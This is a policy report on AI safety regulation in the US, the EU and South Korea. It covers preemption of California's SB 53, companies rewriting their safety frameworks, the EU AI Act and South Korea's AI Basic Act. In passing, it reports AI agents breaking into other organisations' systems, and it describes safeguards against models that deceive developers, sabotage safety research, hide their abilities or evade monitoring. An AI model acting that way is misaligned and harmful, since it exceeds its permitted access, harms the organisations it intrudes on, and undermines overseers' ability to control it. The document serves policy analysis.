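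If a later president told the Justice Department to bring no cases, SB 53 would remain displaced, because preemption depends on the federal statute, not on its enforcement. California could sue under the federal law if it had opted in, but it would first have to learn of an incident the developer had not reported. If the Under Secretary had never written the opt-in rules, the developer could probably ignore the duty to report without either government suing.

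A federal floor would probably preempt California's current reporting duty as weaker, because SB 53 sets a later deadline and covers fewer incidents than the FRONTIER Act. The legislature could respond by adopting a 48-hour deadline and a definition at least as broad as the federal one. Developers would then owe two reports, and California could penalise them for not filing the state report, whatever the president's policy. But if the legislature waited until federal enforcement stopped, California would have no reporting duty of its own in the meantime.

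When a three-year ceiling expired, SB 53 would still be law and would apply again without a vote. If the developer discovered an incident on 1 August 2030, it would have to report the incident to California by 16 August. It would also owe a federal report, unless Congress had let the federal duty expire on the same date as the ceiling. California could not punish the developer for failing to file reports with the state while the ceiling was in force.

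If a ceiling has an expiry date, its supporters must pass a new law to keep it. They sometimes succeed. In 1998 Congress banned new state taxes on internet access for three years, then extended the ban repeatedly and made it permanent in 2016.

### Would one national standard be better?

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast noted that the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions. In the same analysis, CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, 131 of which became law.

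CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, told a panel on 1 December that differing state rules burden smaller businesses most. His example was laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they need to do so (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

Few of these costs come from the frontier laws, whose duties fall mostly on very large companies. Section 9(b) would remove those duties, but the savings clause for minors would leave many age-verification laws in place. A business worried about fifty different sets of AI rules would therefore gain little from Section 9(b).

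The case for federal rules is stronger for catastrophic risk, because the harm would cross state borders. Federal agencies also have classified intelligence that a state emergency office lacks, and a federal office receiving every incident report could notice patterns across companies. Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican whose frontier bill the White House opposed, told the same panel that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

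Fiefia argued that states had acted only because Congress had not, and that they could test different approaches for Congress to copy. He opposed a three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI". California's legislature can amend its definition of an incident as soon as it finds a gap, but under a federal ceiling it would have to wait for Congress or a federal regulator to make the change. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections and let ordinary conflict preemption resolve any direct clashes between state and federal law.

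State laws also keep duties in force when a president does not want them enforced. These laws can bend to political pressure too, as New York rewrote its law and Colorado replaced its own before either took effect. But each of those decisions weakened duties in only one state, while a federal ceiling combined with weak enforcement would weaken them in every state at once.

### After the November 2026 elections

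Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, according to the Texas Tribune report *Energy permitting overhaul headed to Trump means faster reviews* (HPPR, 2026). By Lau and colleagues' seat count, a united Democratic party would need at least four Republican senators to end debate on most bills. To override a veto, it would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

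These results make a ceiling less likely, because it would have to pass a Democratic House where Trahan now favours a floor. A floor would need either the signature of a president who has spent a year trying to remove state AI laws or enough Republican votes to override his veto. Some Republicans may want a deal. Crowell & Moring cite an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, and a new cross-party House caucus on AI safety has more than two dozen members. But neither Fiefia nor Butler expected a comprehensive law within a year. Schruers expected some federal action but questioned how comprehensive it would be.

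The FRONTIER Act will expire if it has not passed by the time the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records the bill's referral to two House committees on the day it was introduced. In September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December.

According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats also gained six governorships, for a total of 30, took full control of six more state governments, and won attorney general's offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. More states may now pass frontier AI laws, and if Congress enacted the FRONTIER Act, more attorneys general might opt in to enforce it. Fiefia, who won a seat in Utah's state senate, plans to bring his bill back in the coming session, although section 9(b) would block its core duties on developers.

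## Can a company weaken its duty by rewriting its own policy?

A company cannot release itself from a statute by changing its own policy. A developer that deleted every mention of incident reports from its safety documents would still have to report a critical safety incident to California within 15 days. But SB 53 requires a large developer to keep the commitments in its own safety framework, so a developer that changes those commitments also changes what the law requires of it.

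### What the law fixes and what it leaves open

SB 53, whose full text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company uses outside assessors, responds to critical safety incidents, takes account of national and international standards, and reviews its risk assessments before deciding to release a model. It must also explain how the company will update the framework.

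A company cannot leave out any of these subjects, because the attorney general can seek a penalty for a framework that does not comply. But a vague promise, such as to consider outside tests where appropriate, is enough to meet the requirement to describe its approach. Such a promise gives the attorney general nothing definite to enforce, unlike a promise to have an outside laboratory test every model before release.

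Under SB 53, a company must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". After a "material modification", it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The law does not define "material", and no official has to approve the change or find the justification convincing. A company could justify dropping a safeguard by saying that its competitors had dropped it, provided this was true.

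SB 53 also bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers may not make such statements about whether they follow their frameworks either. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, but it does not exempt failures to follow a framework. A developer that honestly misreads its framework and skips a required test has still failed to comply, although a court could set a lower penalty.

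New York's amended RAISE Act copies California's framework rules, so developers will be able to rewrite their promises in much the same way. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 also prohibited large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. No company could have rewritten that duty, but the 2026 amendment removed it.

Illinois's SB 315 also follows California's model, as Ziosi and colleagues note. Its annual auditor may notice if a company ignores its own framework, but if the audit tests only compliance with that framework, the company can pass by weakening it first. The audits that California dropped from SB 53 would have had the same limit. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53*, auditors in an earlier draft would have assessed developers' compliance "with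 their own safety protocols".

### Dropping a promised test: an example

Suppose a large developer's framework promises that an outside laboratory will test every new frontier model for the ability to help make biological weapons before release. The company plans to release a model on 1 June 2027, but the test would delay the launch by six weeks, so the company decides to skip it.

| What the company does | Does it break SB 53? |
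|---|---|
| Removes the promise on 15 May, publishes the change and its reasons the same day, and releases the model on 1 June | No |
| Removes the promise on 31 May, releases the model on 1 June, and publishes the change and its reasons on 30 June | Probably not, but the old version on its website could be misleading |
| Leaves the framework alone and releases the model on 1 June | Yes, it has not complied with its framework |
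| Releases the model on 1 June and removes the promise on 10 June | Yes, because the promise still applied on 1 June |

In the second case, the public may not learn of the change until the model has been in use for a month. The transparency report due on release day would give a clue, because it must include how far outside evaluators took part. The attorney general could argue that a company must follow its published policy until it publishes a new one. The company would reply that the legislature gave it 30 days to publish a change it had already made. The law's wording favours the company, though no court has ruled on this.

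In the last two cases, the company would commit a further violation by claiming in its transparency report that it had followed the framework. Changing the framework on 10 June would help only with later models.

A developer can make its own promises harder to withdraw. SB 53 requires its framework to explain how it will be updated, so the developer could promise there to announce any change 60 days in advance. If it then dropped a test it had promised without giving notice, it would break SB 53 by ignoring its own amendment procedure. But no developer has to include this clause, and any that did could later remove it with 60 days' notice.

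### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. The policy set capability levels for the company's models and the safeguards each level required. If Anthropic could not put those safeguards in place in time, the policy committed it to pausing development and deployment.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, dropped the general pledge on 24 February 2026. Anthropic now promises to delay a "highly capable" model in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop such a model, it must delay, but it may resume once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors developing such models can show they have contained catastrophic risk, it must delay until its own safeguards are at least as good. In practice, "highly capable"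 means able to automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, leading research teams in fields such as weapons development or AI itself.

Anthropic said that a company that pauses alone may leave AI development to developers with weaker safeguards. It said this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for. It also introduced regular public reports on the risks from its models and a list of safety goals that it described as "not hard commitments".

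Critics saw dropping the pledge as a broken promise. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that some observers now considered AI companies' safety commitments worthless. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, also disliked the change at first, particularly because it made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. But on balance they preferred an honest statement of the company's limits to a pledge it would not keep. They pointed out that the old pledge had always had an escape clause. In 2023 the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", but from the second version Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capability level without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic also kept all the safeguards already in place. Williams and Freund still worried that other companies would weaken their promises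 without adding reports like Anthropic's.

Anthropic probably did not violate SB 53 when it dropped the pause pledge from its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), although the law had been in force for almost two months. In December 2025, Anthropic had published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and other legal requirements, and said the RSP would remain voluntary. It also wrote that SB 53 stopped companies from abandoning their transparency practices "quietly". That is accurate, but a company can still abandon a specific safeguard openly. Even if the pledge had been in the compliance framework, Anthropic could have removed it by publishing the new version and its reasons for the change.

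The attorney general could reject the company's division between the two documents. SB 53 defines a framework by its content, as documented protocols for assessing, managing and mitigating catastrophic risks, and much of the RSP fits that description. The company would answer that it had published a framework to comply with SB 53 and told the public which document that was. A judge would probably find that persuasive, unless the compliance framework was too thin to meet the law's requirements by itself.

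A company can change a standard as its models approach it. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its next security standard, which no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it held to that standard. Anthropic argued that the few employees able to steal a model did not significantly affect the risks the standard was meant to address.

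The second change concerned the automation of AI research. In its record of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) stated on 10 February that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but that this ability was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. If a model had crossed that threshold, the company would have had to explain in writing how it had reduced the risk of models pursuing misaligned goals. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the threshold with a much higher one and dropped the requirement, so Anthropic removed a specific duty shortly before it might have applied. It had published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway, and its new risk reports may cover similar ground.

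### OpenAI's clause on competitors

OpenAI has a similar policy, the Preparedness Framework, which it rewrote in April 2025. It had promised not to release any model it rated above "medium risk", according to Fortune (2025). The new version allowed it to consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. The Decoder reported that OpenAI could adjust its requirements if another company released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, as long as the adjustment did not increase the overall risk. OpenAI would also have to acknowledge it publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Experts were divided on the update, though some praised OpenAI for publishing it voluntarily.

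A clause like this could protect a company better under SB 53 than a later rewrite would. If OpenAI lowered a safeguard under an exception already in its legal framework, it would be following the framework rather than modifying it, so SB 53 would not require it to publish a justification. The public would have to rely on OpenAI's own promise to acknowledge the adjustment.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also contains a stronger promise to "halt further development" of a model with Critical cyber capabilities until the company has specified adequate safeguards. A model is at this level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. After the Hugging Face break-in, Fortune (2026) quoted the general counsel of Encode AI, an advocacy group, and the founder of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies' safety policies.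 Both thought the models involved appeared to have reached that level.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that another model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold, and that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI had good reason to revise the policy, because when it wrote the policy it had not yet worked out what safeguards such a model would need. But the promised halt lasts only until OpenAI specifies those safeguards, so OpenAI controls both the safeguards and when the halt ends.

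By then OpenAI had also separated its legal commitments from its voluntary ones. On 28 May 2026, it published a Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices meet SB 53 and the European code of practice (OpenAI, 2026). That document describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of OpenAI's approach, including practices that go beyond the law. OpenAI could therefore argue that a promise made only in the Preparedness Framework is voluntary, so breaking it does not violate SB 53.

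### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project made the first prominent allegation that a company had broken its framework under SB 53. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. It was the company's first model rated High for cybersecurity, one level below Critical. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had not put in place the safeguards against misalignment that this rating required, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

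The dispute is about a table in the Preparedness Framework. For models rated High in cybersecurity, one column requires safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" and sets no further condition. The column beside it describes the risks, including that a model could get around OpenAI's monitoring "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

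OpenAI replied that a model needed the safeguards only if it had both abilities, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy. It called the table's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report it published with the model. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, disagreed that the wording was ambiguous and accused OpenAI of using ambiguity as an excuse for neither following its plan nor updating it before the release.

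The Midas Project has the stronger textual argument, because OpenAI could easily have written the condition into the requirement. OpenAI's reading is still plausible, since autonomy is the only risk in that row that safeguards against misalignment would clearly address. OpenAI's evidence about the model is weaker. The company acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on indirect tests and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project argued that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already led international rankings for completing tasks autonomously.

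To win a case, the attorney general would also have to show that OpenAI had used the model internally on a large scale, not just released it to customers, because the disputed safeguard applies to large-scale internal use.

A court would also have to decide whether OpenAI had clarified its framework or changed it. If the original requirement was unconditional, a sentence in a safety report could not remove it, and OpenAI would have had to modify the framework before using the model. If the wording was ambiguous, OpenAI could adopt the reading that suited it without publishing a modification. Unclear wording therefore makes it harder to prove a breach and easier for a company to present a change as a clarification.

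The California attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing state law but could not confirm or deny an investigation. Mission Local's account of SB 53 seven months later mentioned no lawsuit or penalty, so what the table means is still a matter of opinion.

### Do self-written duties reward vague promises?

The main argument for letting companies write their own frameworks is that they know more about their models than legislators do and can act on new evidence sooner. Anthropic's early experience supports this. Its 2023 policy specified how much computing power its staff should use to draw out a model's abilities in tests and required a sixfold safety margin between tests. A year later, the company replaced both with more general requirements after finding that its methods could not predict the margin with confidence. If California had put those numbers in a statute,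 developers would have had to follow them until the legislature changed them.

The same update shows the disadvantage. Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and extended the interval to six months. It argued that more time would produce better tests, which may be true, but most regulated companies cannot double a deadline after missing it.

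SB 53 also gives companies a reason to promise less. Suppose one developer commits to outside testing of every model, while its rival promises only to "consider" it. If both skip a test, only the first has broken the law. Its lawyers will probably advise it to copy the rival's wording next time. The Midas Project makes the broader complaint in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that companies write the standards by which others judge them.

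It is hard to tell how much this incentive has affected companies so far. Anthropic replaced several firm commitments with recommendations and goals in 2026, but it treats that policy as outside SB 53 and gave competition as the reason for the change. Companies also have reasons to be specific. Business customers may want details before they buy, and researchers and journalists can compare companies' frameworks. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, said SB 53 sets a very low floor because a company may choose its own plan and change it as needed. He thought this made an alleged violation especially embarrassing.

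### Misleading statements under other laws

SB 53 does not limit remedies under existing law, so a company that misleads people about its safety practices may also face claims under consumer-protection or securities law, even if the misleading statement is in a voluntary policy.

The FTC treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. It has often brought cases against companies that broke their own privacy policies. In 2004 it acted against Gateway Learning, which had promised not to rent out customers' personal information, began renting it out anyway, and then rewrote its policy to allow this. The FTC alleged that applying the new policy to information collected under the old one was unfair. The company settled and gave up the money it had earned from the rentals.

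A safety promise is harder to fit into this pattern. The FTC would have to show that the promise mattered to customers, and many people choose an AI model for its price or abilities without reading the developer's safety policy. The FTC would have a stronger case if a business had bought a model because of promised security tests. The FTC also usually cannot collect a civil penalty for a first deceptive statement. Instead, it obtains an order, often lasting 20 years, and can seek penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 over alleged violations of a 2012 privacy order. Such an order could make an AI developer's promise much more durable, because the company could not remove the order by publishing a new policy.

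California's attorney general can also sue under the state's unfair competition and false advertising laws, as can customers who lost money because of a misleading statement. These laws can cover statements about a company's conduct as well as its products. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court let a lawsuit proceed over Nike's public claims about working conditions in its suppliers' factories. The court reasoned that Nike had made factual claims about its own operations to persuade people to buy its products. An AI developer's account of its safety tests could be covered for the same reason.

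Securities law protects investors, including those who buy shares in private companies. To win a lawsuit, they must generally show that the company knowingly or recklessly made a false or misleading statement about an important fact, and that they lost money as a result. The Securities and Exchange Commission can act without showing a loss. In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million to settle the commission's charges that it had misled investors about the safety of its 737 MAX. After the first of two fatal crashes, Boeing had assured the public that the aircraft was safe, although an internal review had already found a safety problem with its flight-control software. Boeing did not admit or deny the charges.

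Courts are less receptive to lawsuits based only on a company's stated ideals. Hewlett-Packard's shareholders sued after its chief executive broke the company's published code of ethics. In 2017 a federal appeals court in California ruled against them because it considered such a code "inherently aspirational". Under this approach, a developer could be liable for falsely claiming to have completed a particular test, but probably not for failing to reach a goal it had only promised to "strive" for.

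## How can duties in European and South Korean law be changed?

A developer gains less from rewriting its safety policy under European Union law than under California law. The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most advanced models to assess and reduce serious risks, regardless of their own policies. Only the EU's legislators can repeal that duty, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, can adjust some details and decides when to enforce it. South Korea's government has more freedom to change its rules. It sets the computing-power threshold for the country's main safety duties by decree, and it has postponed fines under its new AI law.

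### How EU rules rank

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) is a "regulation", which in EU law is a statute, not an agency rule as in the United States. The elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the 27 member states, adopt regulations together. Once adopted, a regulation applies directly in every member state.

| Instrument | Who makes it | Who can change or stop it |
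|---|---|---|
| EU treaties | The member states | The member states, unanimously |
| Regulation | Parliament and Council, on a proposal from the Commission | The same bodies; the EU's Court of Justice can annul it |
| Delegated act | The Commission, to change or add details in a regulation | The Commission; Parliament or the Council can block it; the Court can annul it |
| Implementing act | Usually the Commission, to make a regulation work the same way everywhere | The Commission, usually under the eye of a committee of member states; the Court |
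| Guidelines | The Commission | The Commission; they do not bind the Court |
| Code of practice | For AI models, independent experts, with comments from companies and others | Its drafters; any company can leave it |

With few exceptions, only the Commission can propose EU legislation. A new majority in Parliament that disliked the AI Act would therefore need a Commission willing to propose a change, and then the votes of at least 15 national governments representing 65 percent of the EU's population. Those governments face elections at different times, so no single election can replace everyone whose agreement is needed. This also makes it hard to strengthen a duty or restore one that legislators have weakened.

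### What the AI Act requires of model developers

Article 53 covers general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. According to *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024), by the law firm Hogan Lovells, a company must keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Most open-source models are exempt from the first two duties.

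Article 55 adds four duties for models with "systemic risk", the EU's term for the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. Their developers must:

- evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks from its development, release or use;
- track serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay";
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

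The main difference from SB 53 is that Article 55 requires developers to "mitigate" risks, while SB 53 leaves the choice of safeguards to the company. A developer that dropped an important safeguard from its framework could still violate Article 55 if the remaining measures left a serious risk unmitigated. But the Act does not define how much risk is acceptable, so the Commission and eventually the Court would have to decide.

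The duty to report serious incidents has gaps like those in the American laws. The Act defines these incidents by their results, such as death, serious damage to health or property, or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face does not clearly qualify unless it caused serious damage to property or breached rules that protect fundamental rights, such as privacy.

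These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Developers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, a copy of the amended text.

### What the Commission can change alone

The Act presumes that a model is capable enough to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Under Article 51, the Commission "shall" amend this figure by delegated act when necessary to reflect the state of the art (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Classification of General-Purpose AI Models as General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*). It can also use delegated acts to update the criteria for designating individual models and the list of documents that developers must keep.

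The EU treaties allow delegated acts to change only the "non-essential elements" of a law, so the Commission could not use one to delete the duty to report incidents. A delegated act on the threshold takes effect only if neither Parliament nor the Council objects within three months, and either body can extend that period by another three months. Parliament needs a majority of all its members to object, and the Council needs a qualified majority of governments. Either can also revoke the Commission's power, though this would not undo delegated acts already in force.

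Raising the threshold would also not exempt every model below it. A model would lose only the presumption that it has high-impact capabilities, and the extra duties would still apply if tests and other evidence showed that it had them. Its developer would still have to notify the Commission in that case, according to *CHAPTER V*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of the rules. The Commission can also designate a model itself, but it would have to find these models without a simple number to go by, and a developer could dispute the evidence.

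The Commission can change its guidelines without asking Parliament or the Council. For example, it could replace the figure of 10^23 training operations that it published in July 2025 as a rough guide to which models count as general-purpose. A developer relying on generous guidelines would take some risk, because the Court could read the Act more strictly.

### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission proposed the first major changes to the Act on 19 November 2025, in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025). The most important set of duties on "high-risk" AI systems was due to begin on 2 August 2026. These duties cover uses such as screening job applicants, rather than general-purpose models themselves.

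Parliament and the Council first had to agree on a text. Negotiators expected a deal in late April, but a dispute over AI in regulated products delayed it, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Parliament approved the agreed text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. The final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force on 27 July, 250 days after the proposal and six days before the deadline it postponed.

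| Duty | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring or credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Articles 53 and 55, on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | No change |

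The official reason for the delay was that standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that explain how to comply, and some member states had not set up their supervisory authorities. The legislators argued that compliance would cost far more than expected without these.

Critics thought the delay would harm people. Civil society groups had attacked the wider package as a rollback of digital rights, and in a joint opinion in January 2026 the EU's data protection authorities expressed concern about postponing the high-risk rules while AI was spreading quickly. National governments also have an awkward incentive, because those that were late in setting up their authorities could then vote in the Council to postpone the rules for that reason.

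The Commission's point about standards is fair, because a small company can hardly be expected to work out complex requirements by itself. But the Act never made standards a condition of compliance, and a shorter delay might have been enough for large companies with their own legal and technical staff.

The delay will let some systems avoid the high-risk rules permanently, because the rules do not apply to a system already on the market when they begin unless its design later changes significantly. A company that launches a hiring system in November 2027 can therefore keep selling the same design without meeting the rules. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if they were already on the market.

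Parliament and the Council did refuse one request from the Commission, which wanted the high-risk duties to start after it decided that standards and other support were ready, with the dates in the table as the latest possible. The final law has only the fixed dates, so the Commission cannot influence when the duties start by delaying its decision, and another postponement would need another law.

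The legislators also narrowed some duties. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, and now they only have to take measures to help them learn. But the Omnibus also added a ban, starting on 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

The Omnibus left the duties in Articles 51 to 55 unchanged. They had already applied for almost a year when it passed, the AI Office was in place to supervise them, and developers had a code of practice explaining how to comply. None of the Commission's reasons for delaying the high-risk rules applied well to these duties. New York and Colorado also rewrote their laws before companies had to follow them, which suggests that a duty is most vulnerable to change between its adoption and the day it takes effect.

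### What the code of practice does

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turns the Act's broad wording into specific steps. For example, the Act requires incident reports "without undue delay", and the code sets deadlines of two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. Developers have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Those that sign the code's safety chapter must also write a safety framework and give the AI Office each version.

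Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the whole code, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

Signing the code gives a developer a recognised way to show that it complies with Articles 53 and 55. The Commission must also take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. But the European Union noted in the Omnibus that such codes have "limited legal effect" and do not create a presumption that a company has obeyed the law.

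Refusing to sign the code does not exempt a developer either. Under Article 55(2), quoted in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, a company outside the code must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". Meta therefore has the same statutory duties as Google, but must explain how it meets them. If OpenAI left the code, it would lose a convenient way to show compliance and would no longer be bound as a signatory by the five-day deadline, but it would still have to report serious incidents without undue delay.

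Specific promises therefore carry less legal risk in Europe than in California. In Europe, a developer with a vague framework could be unable to show that it had mitigated its risks. This advantage depends on the Commission examining what companies send it.

### How the Commission has used its powers

The AI Office has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can request documents, evaluate models, demand corrective steps and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), a spokesman said in September that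 in extreme cases the Commission can restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

If, during talks with the Commission, the developer of a systemic-risk model offers to take measures, the Commission can also make that offer binding by a formal decision.

Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler describes supervision before August as very cooperative. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August and describes two sets of requests. One set covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of released models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training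 data.

Although the letters were titled "Simple request for information", the Act allows the Commission to fine a developer of a general-purpose model that does not answer a request about the model, or that answers it misleadingly. A company may ignore a simple request about some other AI systems.

The European Commission's AI Office requested information from OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents broke into other organisations' systems during the summer. Both companies had already briefed the Commission voluntarily. According to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office found the documents they had disclosed insufficient. The Commission could ask for more without first showing that a reportable incident had taken place, whereas California's SB 53 requires a company to file an incident report only if such an incident has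 taken place.

Bot Mutiny adds that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses only for research or development before putting them on the market, and one of the two OpenAI models was unreleased. But Article 55 expressly mentions risks from a model's development, and the other OpenAI model was already public. If the exclusion applied, the EU would have little control over risky internal use of a model before its release.

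As far as is known, the Commission has so far enforced the law only by asking companies questions. It says it is also building its own secure environments for testing models, which would let it rely less on what companies report.

### What if the Commission does nothing?

The Commission alone enforces the duties on general-purpose models. If it stopped, no national regulator could take over, whereas a state attorney general in the United States can act when federal officials do not. Tech Policy Press reports growing criticism of European digital rules from the Trump administration, and a Commission worried about trade could quietly open fewer investigations without any change to the Act. There is no public evidence that it has done this with the AI Act.

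Courts offer limited help when the Commission fails to act. Under Article 265 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a member state or another EU institution can sue the Commission for failing to act, but must first formally ask it to act and give it two months to respond. Unlike plaintiffs in an American federal court, the member state or institution does not have to show an injury. Companies and individuals can also sue, but only over a failure to adopt a measure that would be addressed to them or directly affect them.

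A lawsuit over a failure to act is strongest when the law sets a clear task and a deadline. An EU law required the Commission to adopt criteria by December 2013 for identifying hormone-disrupting chemicals, and the Commission missed the deadline. Sweden sued and won in *Sweden v Commission* (2015). The judges declared that the Commission had broken the law, but they could not write the criteria themselves. The Commission adopted the first set only in September 2017.

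Enforcement decisions are much harder to challenge. The Act says that the Commission "may" fine a developer, and in *Star Fruit v Commission* (1989) the Court held that a company could not force the Commission to take a member state to court, because the treaty left that choice to the Commission. A government that asked the Court to order a fine against an AI developer would probably fail for the same reason. The Act's scientific panel of 60 experts can send the Commission a formal alert about a dangerous model, and businesses that build on a model can complain about its developer. The panel and these businesses could embarrass the Commission if it did not act, but they cannot order an investigation.

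### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. The developer of a very large AI system must identify, assess and mitigate its risks throughout its life, maintain a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and send the results to the science ministry. The statute leaves the size threshold to a presidential decree, which sets it at 10^26 training operations and adds conditions about how advanced the system is and how serious its risks are. When the act took effect, the ministry said that no existing model met all of these criteria.

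South Korea's president can change the decree after a public notice period and a cabinet discussion, without a vote in the National Assembly. Under the constitution, a decree must stay within the power the statute grants, and courts can refuse to apply one that exceeds it. This limit is weak here because the statute contains no figure that a judge could compare with a new figure in the decree.

South Korea's penalties are small, with a maximum fine of 30 million won (roughly $20,000). A developer that neglects the safety duties can be fined only if it ignores a ministry order to correct the problem. The ministry announced that it would not impose fines for at least the first year, and would investigate only exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths.

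This deferral resembles the American suspensions of enforcement because officials announced in advance that they would not punish violations. But governments often introduce complicated laws this way, the deferral had a minimum length instead of being repeatedly extended at the last minute, and the ministry did not claim that companies were free to ignore the act. A better test will come after 22 January 2027, when the ministry must decide whether to start imposing fines or extend the delay, neither of which requires the legislature's approval.

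Industry wants more flexibility. *South Korea Passes World’s First AI Laws* (Bordoloi, 2026) describes the act as a bold first step that could also stifle development. Six months after the act took effect, companies were still complaining about the criteria for "high-impact" AI, a category similar to the EU's high-risk systems, according to Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026). The amendments that took effect on 21 July mostly concerned other matters, such as encouraging public bodies to consider AI products first when buying.

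### One change in two systems

Suppose that in 2027 the Commission and the South Korean government each decide to raise their computing threshold tenfold, because training runs have grown.

| | European Union | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Change | From 10^25 to 10^26 operations | From 10^26 to 10^27 operations |
| Instrument | Delegated act | Presidential decree |
| Can legislators stop it beforehand? | Yes, Parliament or the Council can object within three to six months | No, they would have to pass a new law |
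| Models between the old and new figures | Lose the presumption, but keep the duties if their capabilities are high enough | Lose the duties |
| Can legislators reverse it later? | Only if the Commission proposes a law, or makes another delegated act itself | Yes, the National Assembly can write a figure into the statute, though the president can veto it |

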